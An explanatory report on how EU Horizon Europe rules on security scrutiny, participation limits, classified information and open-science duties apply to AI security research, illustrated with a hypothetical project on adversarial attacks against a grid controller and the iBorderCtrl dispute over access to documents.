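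For CoEvolution, CORDIS lists six public deliverables and 23 publications. One deliverable includes threat models, which describe who might attack a system and how. The CORDIS results page for cPAID, *Cloud-based Platform-agnostic Adversarial aI Defence framework*, lists six publications but no deliverables. One of the papers studies "patch attacks", in which an attacker places a printed pattern in front of a camera so that the AI misidentifies what is in the image. GuardAI's CORDIS page, *Enhancing Robustness and Security of Edge AI Systems for Safety-Critical Applications*, also lists six publications and no deliverables. Its papers include one on a simulator for attacks on self-driving vehicles.

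None of these pages mentions a restricted output, but GuardAI has some. KIOS CoE, the University of Cyprus research centre that leads several parts of the project, has published the full list of deliverables with their dissemination levels. Seventeen of the 25 are sensitive and eight are public. Several of the sensitive ones have close counterparts among CoEvolution's public deliverables.

| Subject of the deliverable | GuardAI | CoEvolution |
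|---|---|---|
| Review of the state of the art | Sensitive | Public |
| Attacks and risks, or threat models | Sensitive | Public |
| System architecture | Sensitive | Public |
| Legal and ethical analysis | Sensitive | Public |
| Project handbook | Sensitive | Public |

Some of these differences may be justified. A report on attacks against a particular drone deserves more protection than a general threat model, and reports with similar titles can differ greatly in detail. But GuardAI's project handbook seems unlikely to help an attacker. The consortium has made public its reports on adversarial techniques and its algorithms for protecting data and models, which seem closer to the hazardous part of the work than the handbook does.

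The most likely explanation is that GuardAI's partners restricted many documents for commercial or administrative reasons. The sensitive label allows this, and the list does not show which outputs, if any, are "sensitive for security reasons". Counting sensitive deliverables is therefore a poor way to estimate how much hazardous research the EU funds. It would make GuardAI look far more dangerous than CoEvolution, when the difference may mostly reflect how their partners habitually label documents.

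CORDIS leaves out most of what an outsider would need for a better estimate. It links only to public deliverables and does not show how many others exist. Even public ones can be missing. GuardAI's own list has eight, and CORDIS has none of them. Some of the eight may not be finished, but one is the project website, which already exists. The CORDIS page on the 2023 topic, *Security of robust AI systems*, reproduces the description of the research but not the conditions, so a reader cannot check there whether the Commission flagged the topic. The pages on the three projects also do not show whether national experts examined them, so anywhere from none to all three could have gone to scrutiny through their own answers.

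The digital cluster funds similar research. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) presents six of the agency's projects, most of which deal with matters such as explaining an AI system's decisions or helping people work with it. The exception is TRUMAN, which develops protection against known and new attacks on AI and will test it in marketing, IT security, finance and healthcare. TRUMAN could have fitted the 2023 cybersecurity topic almost as well. A team with this kind of project can often choose between clusters, and its choice also determines which security conditions apply. Few teams would choose a cluster to avoid scrutiny, since any grant is hard to win, but because they have the choice, two very similar projects can reach the experts by different routes or not at all.

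### Limits on who may take part

The last column of the table of cybersecurity topics concerns Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe regulation, which allows the Commission to limit participation in a topic to organisations from certain countries to protect the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. Unlike security scrutiny, which restricts a project's results, Article 22(5) restricts who can take part, so an excluded organisation can still read everything the project publishes.

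The two measures can occur separately. The 2023 topic on cloud computing had a flag but no special limit on participants. The 2024 topic on post-quantum cryptography, encryption that future quantum computers cannot break, had a limit but no flag. All the 2026 and 2027 topics in the table have both, so the two are easy to mistake for a single security rule.

Article 22(5) covered 49 topics in the 2021–2022 work programme, which together had about 4% of the programme's budget. The European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) contains 53, of which 44 are in the digital cluster and seven are the civil security cluster's cybersecurity topics. Many, such as the recycling of raw materials, radiation-resistant chips for satellites, and a network of experts on critical minerals, have nothing to do with dangerous knowledge. In these fields, the EU is mainly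 worried about depending on foreign suppliers. About a dozen of the 53 topics have AI in their titles.

#### Huawei as a test case

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has taken part in Horizon Europe projects through its European subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Germany is legally a German company, so a rule that admits organisations from EU member states would also admit it. The topic-specific conditions for the 2023 call on robust AI would not have excluded such a subsidiary.

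SecureAI's conditions exclude any organisation that a non-eligible country, or an entity from such a country, controls "directly or indirectly". China is neither an EU member nor associated with Horizon Europe, so Huawei's German subsidiary cannot join. The same restriction applies to the other 2026 and 2027 cybersecurity topics in the table. The European Commission has also set a separate condition, covering the whole civil security programme for these years, on Chinese universities linked to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

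These rules keep Huawei's engineers out of project meetings, shared code and unpublished drafts. This matters in AI security because a partner may learn about a weakness months before the operator can repair it. But the rules don't restrict access to published papers. If a SecureAI project publishes a working attack, anyone can download it, including Huawei's staff and criminals with no connection to any state. Only the security scrutiny or the partners' own judgement could prevent publication.

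The exclusion is also broad because it depends on which country a company is controlled from, not on what the company has done. It applies to an American software firm's European laboratory as much as to Huawei. Some of the excluded firms know a great deal about attacks on AI, but a SecureAI consortium could not include them. The example consortium could apply for SecureAI as it stands, because four of its partners are in the EU and Norway is associated. But if an American investor bought a controlling share in the Spanish software company before the deadline, the consortium would have to replace that company.

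#### Tighter limits for general AI

AI topics in the digital cluster have stricter limits than SecureAI in one respect. Under the European Research Council's list, organisations from all associated countries are eligible for SecureAI. But a topic on safe and efficient frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, is restricted to organisations from the EU, the European Economic Area (which adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and associated countries that have passed an assessment. The same limit applies to topics on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to several on robotics. Organisations in China are therefore ineligible for all of these.

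A British university can join a SecureAI project because the United Kingdom is associated with the programme, but it can join the frontier AI project only if the United Kingdom has passed the assessment. This difference makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to keep methods of attack from outsiders, because SecureAI is the topic more likely to produce such methods. The EU wants to own the technology from the frontier AI projects, and it has less to lose commercially if a British partner helps find out how existing systems fail.

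## A project report that becomes EU classified information

Partners allowed to join a project under the limits on participation can still be barred from reading a particular output if it is classified. This can happen even to the university that leads the project.

In the example project, classification affects D3, the report on weaknesses in the Austrian operator's controller. Suppose the national experts recommend splitting D3 into two parts. The main report, which describes the tests and the general pattern of failures, becomes RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED. An annex that names the readings an attacker would have to change becomes CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL, one level higher. Each level has a French and an English name. Most of the heavier obligations begin at CONFIDENTIAL, so the split limits them to a few pages.

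### The four levels

*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* contains the basic rules on EU classified information. It sorts information by the damage that unauthorised disclosure could do to the EU or to one or more member states.

| Level | What disclosure could do | Can Horizon Europe fund it? |
|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Cause exceptionally grave prejudice to their essential interests | No |
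| SECRET | Seriously harm their essential interests | Yes |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Harm their essential interests | Yes |
| RESTRICTED | Be disadvantageous to their interests | Yes |

The test for RESTRICTED refers only to "interests", while the tests for the three higher levels refer to "essential interests". A regional power cut would clearly be disadvantageous to Austria, so the main report meets the test for RESTRICTED. The annex belongs at CONFIDENTIAL only if an attack could harm an essential interest, which is more likely if hospitals or the national network depend on the lines it covers. The decision's definitions do not include "essential interests", so the experts have to use their judgement.

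A collection of classified information may also need a higher classification level than any of its parts. One vulnerable reading may be of little use to an attacker, but a full list, with the size of each change, is close to a plan of attack. This rule matters for AI researchers because they often gather thousands of failures into one file.

Misiak describes TOP SECRET information as "too sensitive to be funded". The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2021/259* (2021), which sets the rules for classified grants, covers only the three lower levels, so a consortium has no procedure for receiving or producing TOP SECRET material. The exclusion probably also has a practical reason, since EU grants spread work across organisations in several countries, many of them universities, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

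### How the guidance would place D3

The national experts follow the Commission's guidance on classifying information in Horizon Europe projects. According to Martínez-Garcia's 2023 summary, sensitivity can come from the subject of the research or from the type of result. The subjects are:

- explosives and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- infrastructure and utilities
- border security
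- intelligent surveillance
- terrorism and organised crime
- digital security
- space

The types of result are threat assessments, vulnerability assessments, specifications, capability assessments, and scenarios based on real incidents or potential threats. All four outputs of the example project concern infrastructure and digital security, so only the type of result can distinguish them.

| Output | Closest type of result | Likely treatment |
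|---|---|---|
| D1, methods paper | None, if the examples come from simulation | No classification |
| D2, benchmark dataset | Scenarios, if the partners copy real incidents | No classification if the grids are invented |
| D3, weaknesses report | Vulnerability assessment | Classification |
| D4, hardened model | None that fits well | Depends on the expert |

The summary has no entry for AI, but it describes the July 2021 version of the guidance, and the Commission may have added an AI entry since. Misiak's March 2026 slides still refer applicants to guidance with the same title, and none of the slides' examples of sensitive information mentions AI.

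Without such an entry, the experts have to classify AI research by what the AI controls. This works for D3 because power grids are on the list, and a report on a grid's weaknesses would be sensitive whether or not the controller used AI. It works less well for an attack that makes many commercial language models ignore their safety rules. "Digital security" is broad enough to include the attack, but no particular operator or installation is at risk, and an expert would struggle to say which state's interests a leak would harm.

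Trained models are another gap. The 2015 decision defines a document as any recorded information, whatever its physical form, so a file of model weights (the numbers that a model has learned) can be classified just as a report can. But an expert who works from a list of assessments and specifications may not think to ask what somebody could do with the file.

### The documents attached to the grant

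Because D3 will contain classified information, the consortium's grant agreement must include a Security Aspects Letter, a standard set of security conditions in the European Commission's template. The partners add the names of the organisations and staff that need clearances and any relevant agreements with non-EU countries, but they cannot change the rest of the text.

Besides keeping D3 secret, the partners must follow instructions from their national security authorities and have plans to protect the material in an emergency. They also need written consent to use information produced for the funding body for any purpose outside the grant. The Estonian institute could not reuse the annex in its next project without that consent, even if its own staff had found most of the weaknesses.

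A Security Classification Guide is attached to the letter. It consists of two tables, one for classified material that the project will use and another for classified outputs that it will produce. The example project needs only the second. For each output, the guide gives the level, the date, and the organisations involved with their roles. An organisation that is not in the guide has no access, even if it is a partner in the project. The entries for D3 might look like this:

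| Organisation | Main report (RESTRICTED) | Annex (CONFIDENTIAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch university (project leader) | Security manager and main contributor | Not listed |
| Estonian institute | Contributor | Security manager and main contributor |
| Austrian grid operator | Contributor | Contributor |
| Spanish software company | Reader only | Not listed |
| Norwegian university | Blind contributor | Not listed |

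A blind contributor helps produce an output but cannot see it. For example, the Norwegian university could write part of the search program and hand it to the partners who run the tests. This keeps useful expertise in the project, but the Norwegian team would never learn how well its program worked on the real controller. That is a serious handicap in AI research, where people usually improve a method by studying its failures.

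The funding body must approve the guide before it signs the grant, and must approve any later changes in writing. Horizon Europe also has a common rulebook, the Programme Security Instruction. Such instructions cover clearances, document transport, electronic transmission, releases to other countries and incident reporting, according to slides from Spain's National Security Office in Martínez-Garcia's presentation. Innovation Israel says that classification also adds security deliverables and a separate work package to the project.

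### The security officer and the advisory board

The consortium has to name a Project Security Officer, who makes sure the partners follow the rules on handling classified information. One officer is enough for the whole project. In the template, the consortium has to include a short CV showing the officer's experience in security management, which few machine-learning researchers will have. The Austrian operator is the most likely partner to employ someone suitable.

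The Security Advisory Board reads the project's outputs throughout the project, looks for sensitive information and proposes changes in classification. Its members are future users of the results or outside reviewers who know the security issues in the field. Both the officer and the board members should have the appropriate clearance.

In the example project, the board may be most useful in reviewing the outputs that the experts left unclassified. D2 is supposed to contain only invented grids. If a researcher improves the dataset by adding a manipulation that worked on the Austrian controller, the public file will contain part of the classified annex. A board member who knows about attacks on AI would have a fair chance of noticing this, but one who knows only about document security probably would not. The consortium therefore needs someone who understands adversarial machine learning and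 has a clearance or is willing to apply for one. There are probably few such people, and some of them will work for organisations that compete with the partners.

### What RESTRICTED requires and what begins at CONFIDENTIAL

Commission Decision 2019/1962 sets the everyday handling rules for RESTRICTED information, and Decision 2019/1961 sets them for CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET information. Together with the rules on grants, these decisions treat the two parts of D3 very differently.

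| | Main report (RESTRICTED) | Annex (CONFIDENTIAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Staff who need it for their work and have had a security briefing | The same, with a personnel security clearance |
| Premises | No clearance, unless national law requires one | Facility security clearance |
| Paper copies | Locked office furniture | A safe or strong room in a secured area |
| Register | Not required | Staff record each document when they send or receive it |
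| Computers | Accredited system | Accredited system, also protected against stray electronic signals |
| Electronic transmission | Approved encryption | Approved encryption |
| Reading it at another partner's site | No formal visit request under EU rules | Request through the security authorities |

Most universities can therefore handle the main report. Staff need a reason to read it, a briefing, a locked cabinet and a suitable computer. Under the European Commission's 2021 decision, they do not in principle need security clearances. Some member states require clearances even for RESTRICTED information, but they cannot impose this requirement on partners in other countries. The Spanish slides list France and Belgium among the countries that had no equivalent national level in 2023 and therefore treated RESTRICTED information in a special way. Martínez-Garcia advises partners to contact their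 national security authority as soon as they learn that a project will involve information classified RESTRICTED or higher.

The annex requires two kinds of clearance. A facility security clearance shows that an organisation can protect classified material on its premises. A personnel security clearance follows an investigation into an individual's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. The partners ask the funding body to request a facility clearance, but ask their own national authority directly to start investigating a staff member. In some countries, the organisation must have its clearance before its staff can get theirs.

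In the example, only the Estonian institute and the Austrian operator need facility clearances, and the grant can be signed once one of them has its clearance. Martínez-Garcia's slides indicate that clearances must be up to date when the relevant part of the work begins, so the other can get its clearance later.

The Dutch university could still contribute to the annex without building a secure room. The template allows cleared staff from an organisation without facility clearance to work at one that has it. A Dutch researcher could therefore do the work in Estonia if the partners add the university to the guide and Dutch rules allow the university to obtain a personal clearance for that researcher.

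For such visits, the visitor's organisation should generally get a request to the host's security authority at least 15 working days in advance. The request counts as approved if nobody has objected by five working days before the visit. A request can cover repeated visits for up to a year, which would suit a researcher who travels to Estonia every month. The procedure is much less suitable when a team finds something odd and wants a colleague to look at it the next day.

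Independent experts who review the annex for the funding body also need a clearance before they receive a contract, and the funding body should check this at least six months ahead. It must therefore consider clearance as well as knowledge of AI when choosing a reviewer, and may have to settle for someone who is cleared to read the annex but does not know enough to judge the method behind it.

### Shared servers and commercial clouds

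The rules on computer systems are likely to cause a university AI group the most trouble, even at RESTRICTED level. The 2021 decision requires the Security Aspects Letter to cover the accreditation of any system that handles RESTRICTED information. Accreditation is formal approval that a system is secure enough for a given level.

A typical group trains its models on a cluster shared with other departments. It keeps its code in an online repository, records its experiments on a commercial website and writes its papers in a shared online editor. These systems would not normally be accredited. The group also cannot write D3 on an ordinary laptop and move the finished file to a secure computer, because the handling rules apply as soon as somebody creates the information. The rules cover processing, display and storage as well as transmission.

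The partners can avoid much of the problem by separating the work. They can develop the search program on the university cluster, using simulated grids, because D1 and D2 are unclassified. They can then copy the program onto an isolated, accredited computer at the Estonian institute, where they test the copy of the Austrian controller, write D3, and check anything before it leaves the machine.

This arrangement is practical because a grid controller can be small. If the project tested a large language model, the isolated machine might need dozens of expensive graphics processors, which few consortia could buy for one report. The computer rules are therefore harder to meet in research on large general models than in research on small specialised ones.

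#### Logs, training data and the hardened model

The classification guide lists deliverables, but AI experiments produce sensitive material before anyone writes a report. A log file may record every altered reading that caused the controller to disconnect a healthy line. If the guide covers only the report, a researcher could easily treat the log as ordinary data. The consortium would be safer if the guide's entry for D3 also named the raw test results.

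D4 is more awkward. The most direct way to harden a controller is to retrain it on the attacks that defeated the old version, and those attacks are in the annex. The Spanish company is going to do the retraining, but in the example it has no access to the annex. The partners have three ways out of this:

- They can retrain the controller on attacks from simulation, which is simple but may leave the real weaknesses in place.
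- They can have the Estonian institute do the retraining on its isolated machine, which requires more computing power there.
- They can get clearances for the Spanish company, which may take longer than the project can afford.

Even then, someone with both the old controller and D4 could compare their responses to the same readings and perhaps work out which weakness the partners had removed. This is a good reason to withhold D4 from other readers until the operator has replaced the old controller, as the partners have already promised.

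#### Cloud providers and AI assistants

A commercial cloud would need accreditation like any other system. The funding body might also treat the provider as a subcontractor for classified work. In that case, the funding body would have to give written consent, and the provider would have to be registered in a member state or in a country that has an agreement with the EU on classified information. The United States has such an agreement, so this rule alone would not exclude an American provider. The provider would also need a facility clearance to store the annex. An isolated computer is almost certainly simpler for a single report.

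Staff could also break the rules without meaning to. A researcher who pastes two paragraphs of the main report into a public chatbot to improve the English commits a breach of security, because the chatbot runs on a system without accreditation. The breach becomes a "compromise" if unauthorised people receive any of the information. Under the European Commission's 2015 decision, even a suspected breach must be reported immediately to the Commission's security authority. According to the Commission's slides of November 2025, the security directorate of its human resources department investigates breaches in research projects, in cooperation with the member states. The briefing for D3's readers should cover AI assistants explicitly, because many researchers now use them without thinking of them as outside systems.

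### Partners and staff from outside the EU

A partner from a non-EU country can see classified outputs only if its country has a security of information agreement with the EU or, in some cases, an administrative arrangement with the Commission. The Commission's 2022 template lists agreements with 13 countries:

- Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland
- the United Kingdom and Ukraine
- Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia
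- Israel, Australia and the United States

Norway's agreement makes it possible to give the Norwegian university access to D3, but the university also needs a reason to read the report and an entry in the classification guide. In the example, the partners decided that the university did not need the results, so it is a blind contributor. They could ask to change this later.

Türkiye is associated with Horizon Europe but was not on the 2022 list. A Turkish university could work on D1 and D2 and be a blind contributor to D3, but the consortium could not let it read D3 unless Türkiye has since gained an agreement.

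The list of agreements also differs from the list of countries that can receive funding, so a consortium has to check both. The United States has an agreement on classified information but is not associated with Horizon Europe, so American organisations normally pay for their own participation. Türkiye's researchers can receive EU money but may be unable to read what their partners produce with it.

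The agreements apply to the country where an organisation is registered. An Indian doctoral student at the Dutch university belongs to an EU organisation, so EU rules allow the student to read the RESTRICTED main report after a briefing, if the work requires it. To read the annex, the student would need a clearance under the national law of the place where they read it. AI groups recruit worldwide, and some members may find it difficult to get a clearance. Group leaders may then assign the classified work by nationality, even if someone else understands the attack best.

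### Who controls D3 and who can declassify it

Every piece of EU classified information has an originator, the body under whose authority it was created. The originator controls changes to its classification level. Under the Security Aspects Letter, the Commission exercises the originator's rights over D3, although the Dutch university's researchers wrote most of the main report and the report is about the Austrian operator's controller.

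Within the EU administration, the originator is in principle the funding body. But HaDEA, which would manage the example grant, is an executive agency that runs programmes on behalf of Commission departments. When such an agency manages a grant, the department concerned is responsible for determining the classification, and it can also exercise the originator's rights if its arrangement with the agency provides for this.

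Under these rules, the operator cannot lower the classification of a report about its own equipment once D3 exists. It also cannot pass the annex to the controller's manufacturer unless the manufacturer has a facility clearance and the partners have listed it as a reader. Because the manufacturer may be the only company able to repair the fault, the consortium should name it in the guide from the start.

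#### Lowering the level

Under the European Commission's decision, downgrading lowers a report's classification level, while declassification removes the classification. Both normally need the originator's prior written consent. Commission departments should keep a classification only for as long as necessary, so the partners can argue for either change once the weakness has gone.

If the operator replaced its controller a year after the tests, the Security Advisory Board could propose downgrading the annex to RESTRICTED and declassifying the main report. The partners would request an amendment to the grant agreement. DG HOME assesses such requests, involving the project officer and the board. If the originator agrees, the partners can change the markings.

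Replacing one controller might not settle whether to declassify the report. Other operators may use models with the same weakness, and DG HOME would have to weigh the danger to them against the benefit of letting them read the report. The best compromise may be to declassify everything except the altered readings.

The timing could also cause problems. *Secure Societies SC7 Calls 2019*, a presentation on security for Horizon 2020 applicants, states that a consortium remains responsible for protecting classified information after its project ends. By then, the money for the secure computer has run out, the advisory board may have stopped meeting, and some of the researchers will have moved to other jobs. The Commission's November 2025 slides list revising outputs from finished projects among its tasks, so a former partner can still raise the question. But it would have to do the work without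 project funding, and a university may find it easier to leave the report in the safe.

The partners can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance when the classification should be reviewed. They could propose that DG HOME review D3 when the operator confirms that it has switched off the old controller, or six months before the project ends, whichever comes first. The Commission would not have to lower the level, but the review would happen while the people who understand the report were still available.

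### Other funding bodies and a proposed common law

If the consortium had applied for SecureAI, the flagged topic on attack-resistant AI, its funding body would have been the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026). The centre has its own security rules, including rules on sensitive information (European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, 2025). The four classification levels are the same across the EU, but who approves the partners' computers and who acts as originator could differ from a HaDEA grant, so partners in a SecureAI project should check both.

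The European Commission (2022) proposed a regulation to streamline the separate information security rules of the EU's institutions and bodies. It would also affect organisations that receive sensitive or classified information through EU grants, according to BILL's *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union*, which tracks the proposal. The page lists the European Parliament as still preparing its first-reading position, with the latest activity in October 2025. A document list from the Council of the EU (2026) includes a newer paper on part of the text, so the member states were still discussing it in 2026. Common rules would let a university that works with several EU bodies prepare one set of procedures for all of them.

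### What the public can see of classified AI projects

There seems to be no well-documented public example of an AI or cybersecurity project with classified outputs. This is weak evidence about how many exist, because CORDIS, the EU's project database, links only to public deliverables. Its page for *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, a project whose title suggests a subject close to the example project's, lists reports on communication activities in months 6, 18 and 36. The page would look the same if the project also had a classified report on a real installation.

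Training material for applicants gives almost as little detail. Martínez-Garcia shows a real proposal to explain the security forms, but masks part of its number and calls it FANTASTIC, presumably a pseudonym.

GuardAI, the EU project on AI in drones and vehicles, studies attacks on AI, but its published list marks all 25 deliverables as either public or sensitive, and none as classified. One project is weak evidence, but this is consistent with the guidance. GuardAI's partners can study attacks on a type of system without reporting the weaknesses of a particular installation, whereas D3 is a strong candidate for classification because of its link to a real operator.

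## What an AI project must publish and what it may withhold

Once D3 is classified, the partners can no longer decide for themselves whether to publish it. The grant agreement requires them to share their findings from the example project's other three outputs unless they have a permitted reason not to.

### The duties to publish

Articles 14 and 39 of the Horizon Europe regulation contain the general duties on open science and on sharing results. The grant agreement turns these into contract terms, with confidentiality in Article 13 and dissemination and open science in Article 17. The details of both articles are in the European Commission's *Annex 5 Specific rules* (2022). The Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) explains these terms, and the Programme Guide adds practical advice. Of these three documents, only the grant agreement binds the partners, according to *Open Science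 and Research Data Management*.

The annex contains four duties that matter here:

- The partners must disseminate their results as soon as feasible, in a publicly available format.
- They must give immediate open access to every peer-reviewed article about their results.
- They must write a data management plan and keep it up to date.
- They must deposit their digital research data in a trusted repository and make it "as open as possible as closed as necessary".

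Open access means anyone can read or download something online free of charge. For an article, the partners must put the published version or the final accepted manuscript in a repository by the day of publication. The licence must let anyone copy and adapt the text, as long as they credit the authors. The repository entry must also list any data, software or other tools that a reader would need to check the conclusions, but this part of the annex does not require the partners to provide the tools themselves.

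### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

A research team that worries about misuse has to decide whether to publish a finding, whether the article can be behind a paywall, and whether to release the data, and different rules apply to each decision.

| Decision | Permitted reasons | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a result | Intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests | The partner that owns the result, unless another partner objects or the funding body has restricted it |
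| Publishing an article behind a paywall | None | Nobody, because the annex has no exception |
| Withholding data | Legitimate interests or other constraints | The partners, who must give their reasons in the data management plan |

The team can therefore delay a paper, leave something out of it or not write it, but it cannot use a paywall to limit who reads it. A paywall would be a poor safeguard, since an attacker can pay for the article or find someone with a subscription. The partners can still choose a subscription journal if they put the manuscript in a repository at the same time. They would have to pay any publication fee themselves, because the grant reimburses fees only for fully open-access venues.

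The duty to disseminate results does not require a peer-reviewed article. A public report or a conference talk can also satisfy it.

Before disseminating a result, a partner must normally give the others at least 15 days' notice and enough information to judge it. Another partner can object within 15 days if it can show that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. The result then cannot be published until the partners have taken steps to protect those interests.

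The rule protects only the partners' own interests. In the example project, the Austrian grid operator could object to a passage in D1 that made its controller recognisable, but the Spanish software company could not object just because it thought the paper would endanger grids in other countries. The notice goes only to the partners, and unless the national experts have restricted an output, the annex does not require anyone outside the consortium to check a paper for hazards before publication.

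### Is danger a permitted reason to withhold data?

The annex gives two exceptions to open data. Partners can withhold data if open access would be "against the beneficiary's legitimate interests, including regarding commercial exploitation". They can also withhold it if access would be "contrary to any other constraints", in particular the EU's competitive interests or the partner's obligations under the grant agreement.

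Neither exception mentions misuse. A consortium that withheld dangerous data would probably still be within the rules, because the wording leaves room for other reasons and a serious risk of crime is a constraint in any ordinary sense. But it would have to argue that its reason qualifies, whereas a company that wants to sell its dataset can quote the text.

The consortium has a much stronger case for withholding an output if the national experts have restricted it, because the restriction is then an obligation under the grant agreement, and the second exception explicitly mentions such obligations. A consortium whose project never went to the experts, perhaps because the applicants answered no to every security question, has no such restriction to rely on.

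The exceptions apply to open access but not to deposit. Read literally, the annex requires partners to put even withheld data in a trusted repository, with access closed. The European Commission's Programme Guide supports this reading. It distinguishes open data from "FAIR" data (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) and recommends that data be FAIR even when access is restricted.

Depositing research data in a repository is usually sensible, because the data might otherwise disappear when a researcher changes jobs. If the data is a collection of attacks, however, depositing it puts a copy on a server the partners may not control, and a public catalogue entry reveals that it exists. The partners can leave details out of the entry where necessary to protect their interests. They would be wise to agree with the funding body on how to store any dangerous file before depositing it.

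#### What goes into the data management plan

The plan describes each dataset, the standards it follows, where the partners will keep it and who is responsible for it. It also covers how and when other people can get access, and under which security or privacy restrictions. The partners update the plan during the project, for example when an experiment produces an unexpected kind of data.

A good justification for withholding data would state which part is withheld, why, who can still request it and when the partners will reconsider. It should not reveal the weakness, because attackers may be able to read the plan, which the Commission recommends making public unless there is a legitimate reason to keep it confidential.

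Applicants also have some reason to promise more openness than they later want. Outside the European Research Council's programme, evaluators consider open science when they assess a proposal, so a team that plans to release everything may look better than one that wants to decide after seeing the results.

### Whether code and model weights count as data

The annex does not define "data", but it defines "research outputs" as publications, data, and other engineered results such as software, algorithms, models and workflows. The open-access duties cover publications and data. The Programme Guide of May 2025 describes open access to software, models and algorithms as "not required but strongly recommended".

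Neither document mentions model weights. The open-data duty is better read as covering training data, test inputs and experiment logs, but not weights or code. Both documents list models separately from data, and weights are the main part of what AI researchers call a model. An official could still argue that weights are data, because they are numbers computed from data.

Project partners can withhold a program that finds new attacks, or a model on which attackers could practise, without using an exception, yet they need a written reason to withhold the list of attacks that the program found. The Commission probably had commercial software in mind when it made this distinction, not hazards. The distinction helps a cautious team, but it also lets a company keep a harmless model closed when other researchers could have learned from it.

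The general duty to disseminate results still applies to code and models. A public report describing the model and its performance would normally satisfy this duty.

### The rules applied to D1, D2 and D4

The table shows how the rules apply to the three outputs. Its last row assumes that the national experts have recommended restricting an output, so it carries the label "sensitive for security reasons".

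| | D1, methods paper | D2, benchmark dataset | D4, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default duty | Open access on the day of publication | Deposit, then open access by the deadline in the plan | Share the findings, with open weights and code only recommended |
| Available exemption | None after publication, but the partners can delay the paper or leave things out | Legitimate interests or other constraints | None needed to keep the files closed |
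| Justification | Intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests, if the partners withhold a result | Written reasons in the data management plan | None required for the files, though the plan should cover them |
| Effect of the security label | Written approval before the restricted information appears | Written approval before anyone outside the agreed list gets the data | The same, including for new customers |

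#### D1, the methods paper

The partners can time D1 to reduce the risk. Results are due "as soon as feasible", which should leave room to wait a few months while the operator replaces its controller. The Commission encourages but does not require researchers to post preprints (manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed). If the partners want to omit anything, they have to do so before posting the first preprint, because they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

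Leaving out the search program makes the paper harder to check. The Programme Guide requires partners to give digital or physical access to the data or other results needed to validate a paper, as far as their legitimate interests or other constraints allow. The University of Trento's *OpenScience obligations Horizon Europe* (2024) also lists this duty, with exceptions. Under the European Commission's annex, however, the duty applies only where the call conditions impose it, so the partners should check those conditions.

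On-site access could be a good compromise. A researcher who doubted the results could visit the Dutch university and run the program on the simulated grid without taking a copy.

#### D2, the benchmark dataset

The manipulated measurements in D2 are working attacks on simulated controllers. Even after the partners move any that also defeat the Austrian controller to D3, some of those left in D2 may work on controllers the partners have never tested.

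The partners could publish the normal measurements and the weaker attacks, and give the strongest attacks only to grid operators and known researchers. This would be harder to justify than it sounds, because the first exception covers only the partners' interests. The Austrian operator's controller withstands these attacks, so its interests give little reason to withhold them. The partners would have to rely on "other constraints" or, before the grant is signed, persuade the national experts to restrict the strongest attacks.

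Other teams need difficult attacks to find out whether their own controllers are safe, so a benchmark with only easy ones could give them false confidence. Withholding the difficult attacks would also achieve very little if the partners released the search program with D1, since anyone could run it and find similar attacks. The partners therefore have to decide on D1's code and D2's data together.

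#### D4, the hardened model

The partners have promised to keep D4 closed until the Austrian operator has replaced its controller, and the open-science rules allow this. But they must also use their best efforts to exploit their results for up to four years after the project, for instance through product sales or licensing. The Spanish company could do this by selling the controller to grid operators while keeping the weights confidential.

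If a security restriction limits D4 to named groups, the company may need the funding body's written approval before selling to each new customer. That requirement would be reasonable if the model helps attackers, but excessive if an expert restricted it out of general caution.

Some calls also contain a public emergency clause, under which the funding body can require partners to provide immediate open access to any research output. If open access would harm the partners' legitimate interests, they must instead license the output on fair terms to organisations that need it. During a wave of attacks on power grids, such a clause could get D4 to other operators quickly.

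### What the sensitive label adds

Misiak's definition of the sensitive label covers commercial secrets, confidential data and valuable results awaiting a patent. The partners normally choose the label themselves in these cases.

When the label follows a recommendation from the national experts, nobody can disclose the information without the funding body's written approval. The European Commission's annex applies this rule to the information as well as the deliverable, so a researcher needs the same approval to publish a restricted table from D2 in a conference paper.

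EU institutions have free access to project results for policy purposes under either form of the label. In the civil security cluster, national authorities have a similar right if they first sign an agreement that covers confidentiality. More officials could therefore read the results of a project under SecureAI, the flagged topic in that cluster, than those of the example project, which belongs to the digital cluster.

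### iBorderCtrl and the lie detector at the border

The ordinary "sensitive" label can also protect information that is embarrassing or commercially useful but not dangerous. The best-documented dispute over this kind of secrecy concerns iBorderCtrl, a Horizon 2020 project that began in September 2016 and was due to run for three years. It tested technology for border checks, including a system meant to detect lies from tiny movements in travellers' faces as they answered questions.

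In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and later a member of the European Parliament, requested the project's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to documents held by EU bodies. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant, refused most of the request, and Breyer sued in March 2019.

#### What the agency withheld and why

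The dispute covered 14 documents. REA had refused 11 of them completely and released three with passages blacked out. In its final decision it relied on a single ground, the commercial interests of the consortium's members. The General Court of the European Union's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judgment in case T-158/19, sets out the agency's argument in detail. REA expected four kinds of harm from disclosure:

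- Competitors could anticipate the members' strategies and weak points when bidding for contracts.
- They could copy the members' methods or gain an unfair advantage in applying for patents.
- The members would find it harder to attract investors.
- The members' reputation could suffer.

REA also argued that researchers would be less willing to join EU projects if they could not trust the agency to keep their documents confidential. This argument has some merit, because companies bring their own know-how to these projects, and a rival that paid for none of the work could benefit from reading a detailed progress report. The programme's rules also give participants ownership of their results, even though the public helped pay for them.

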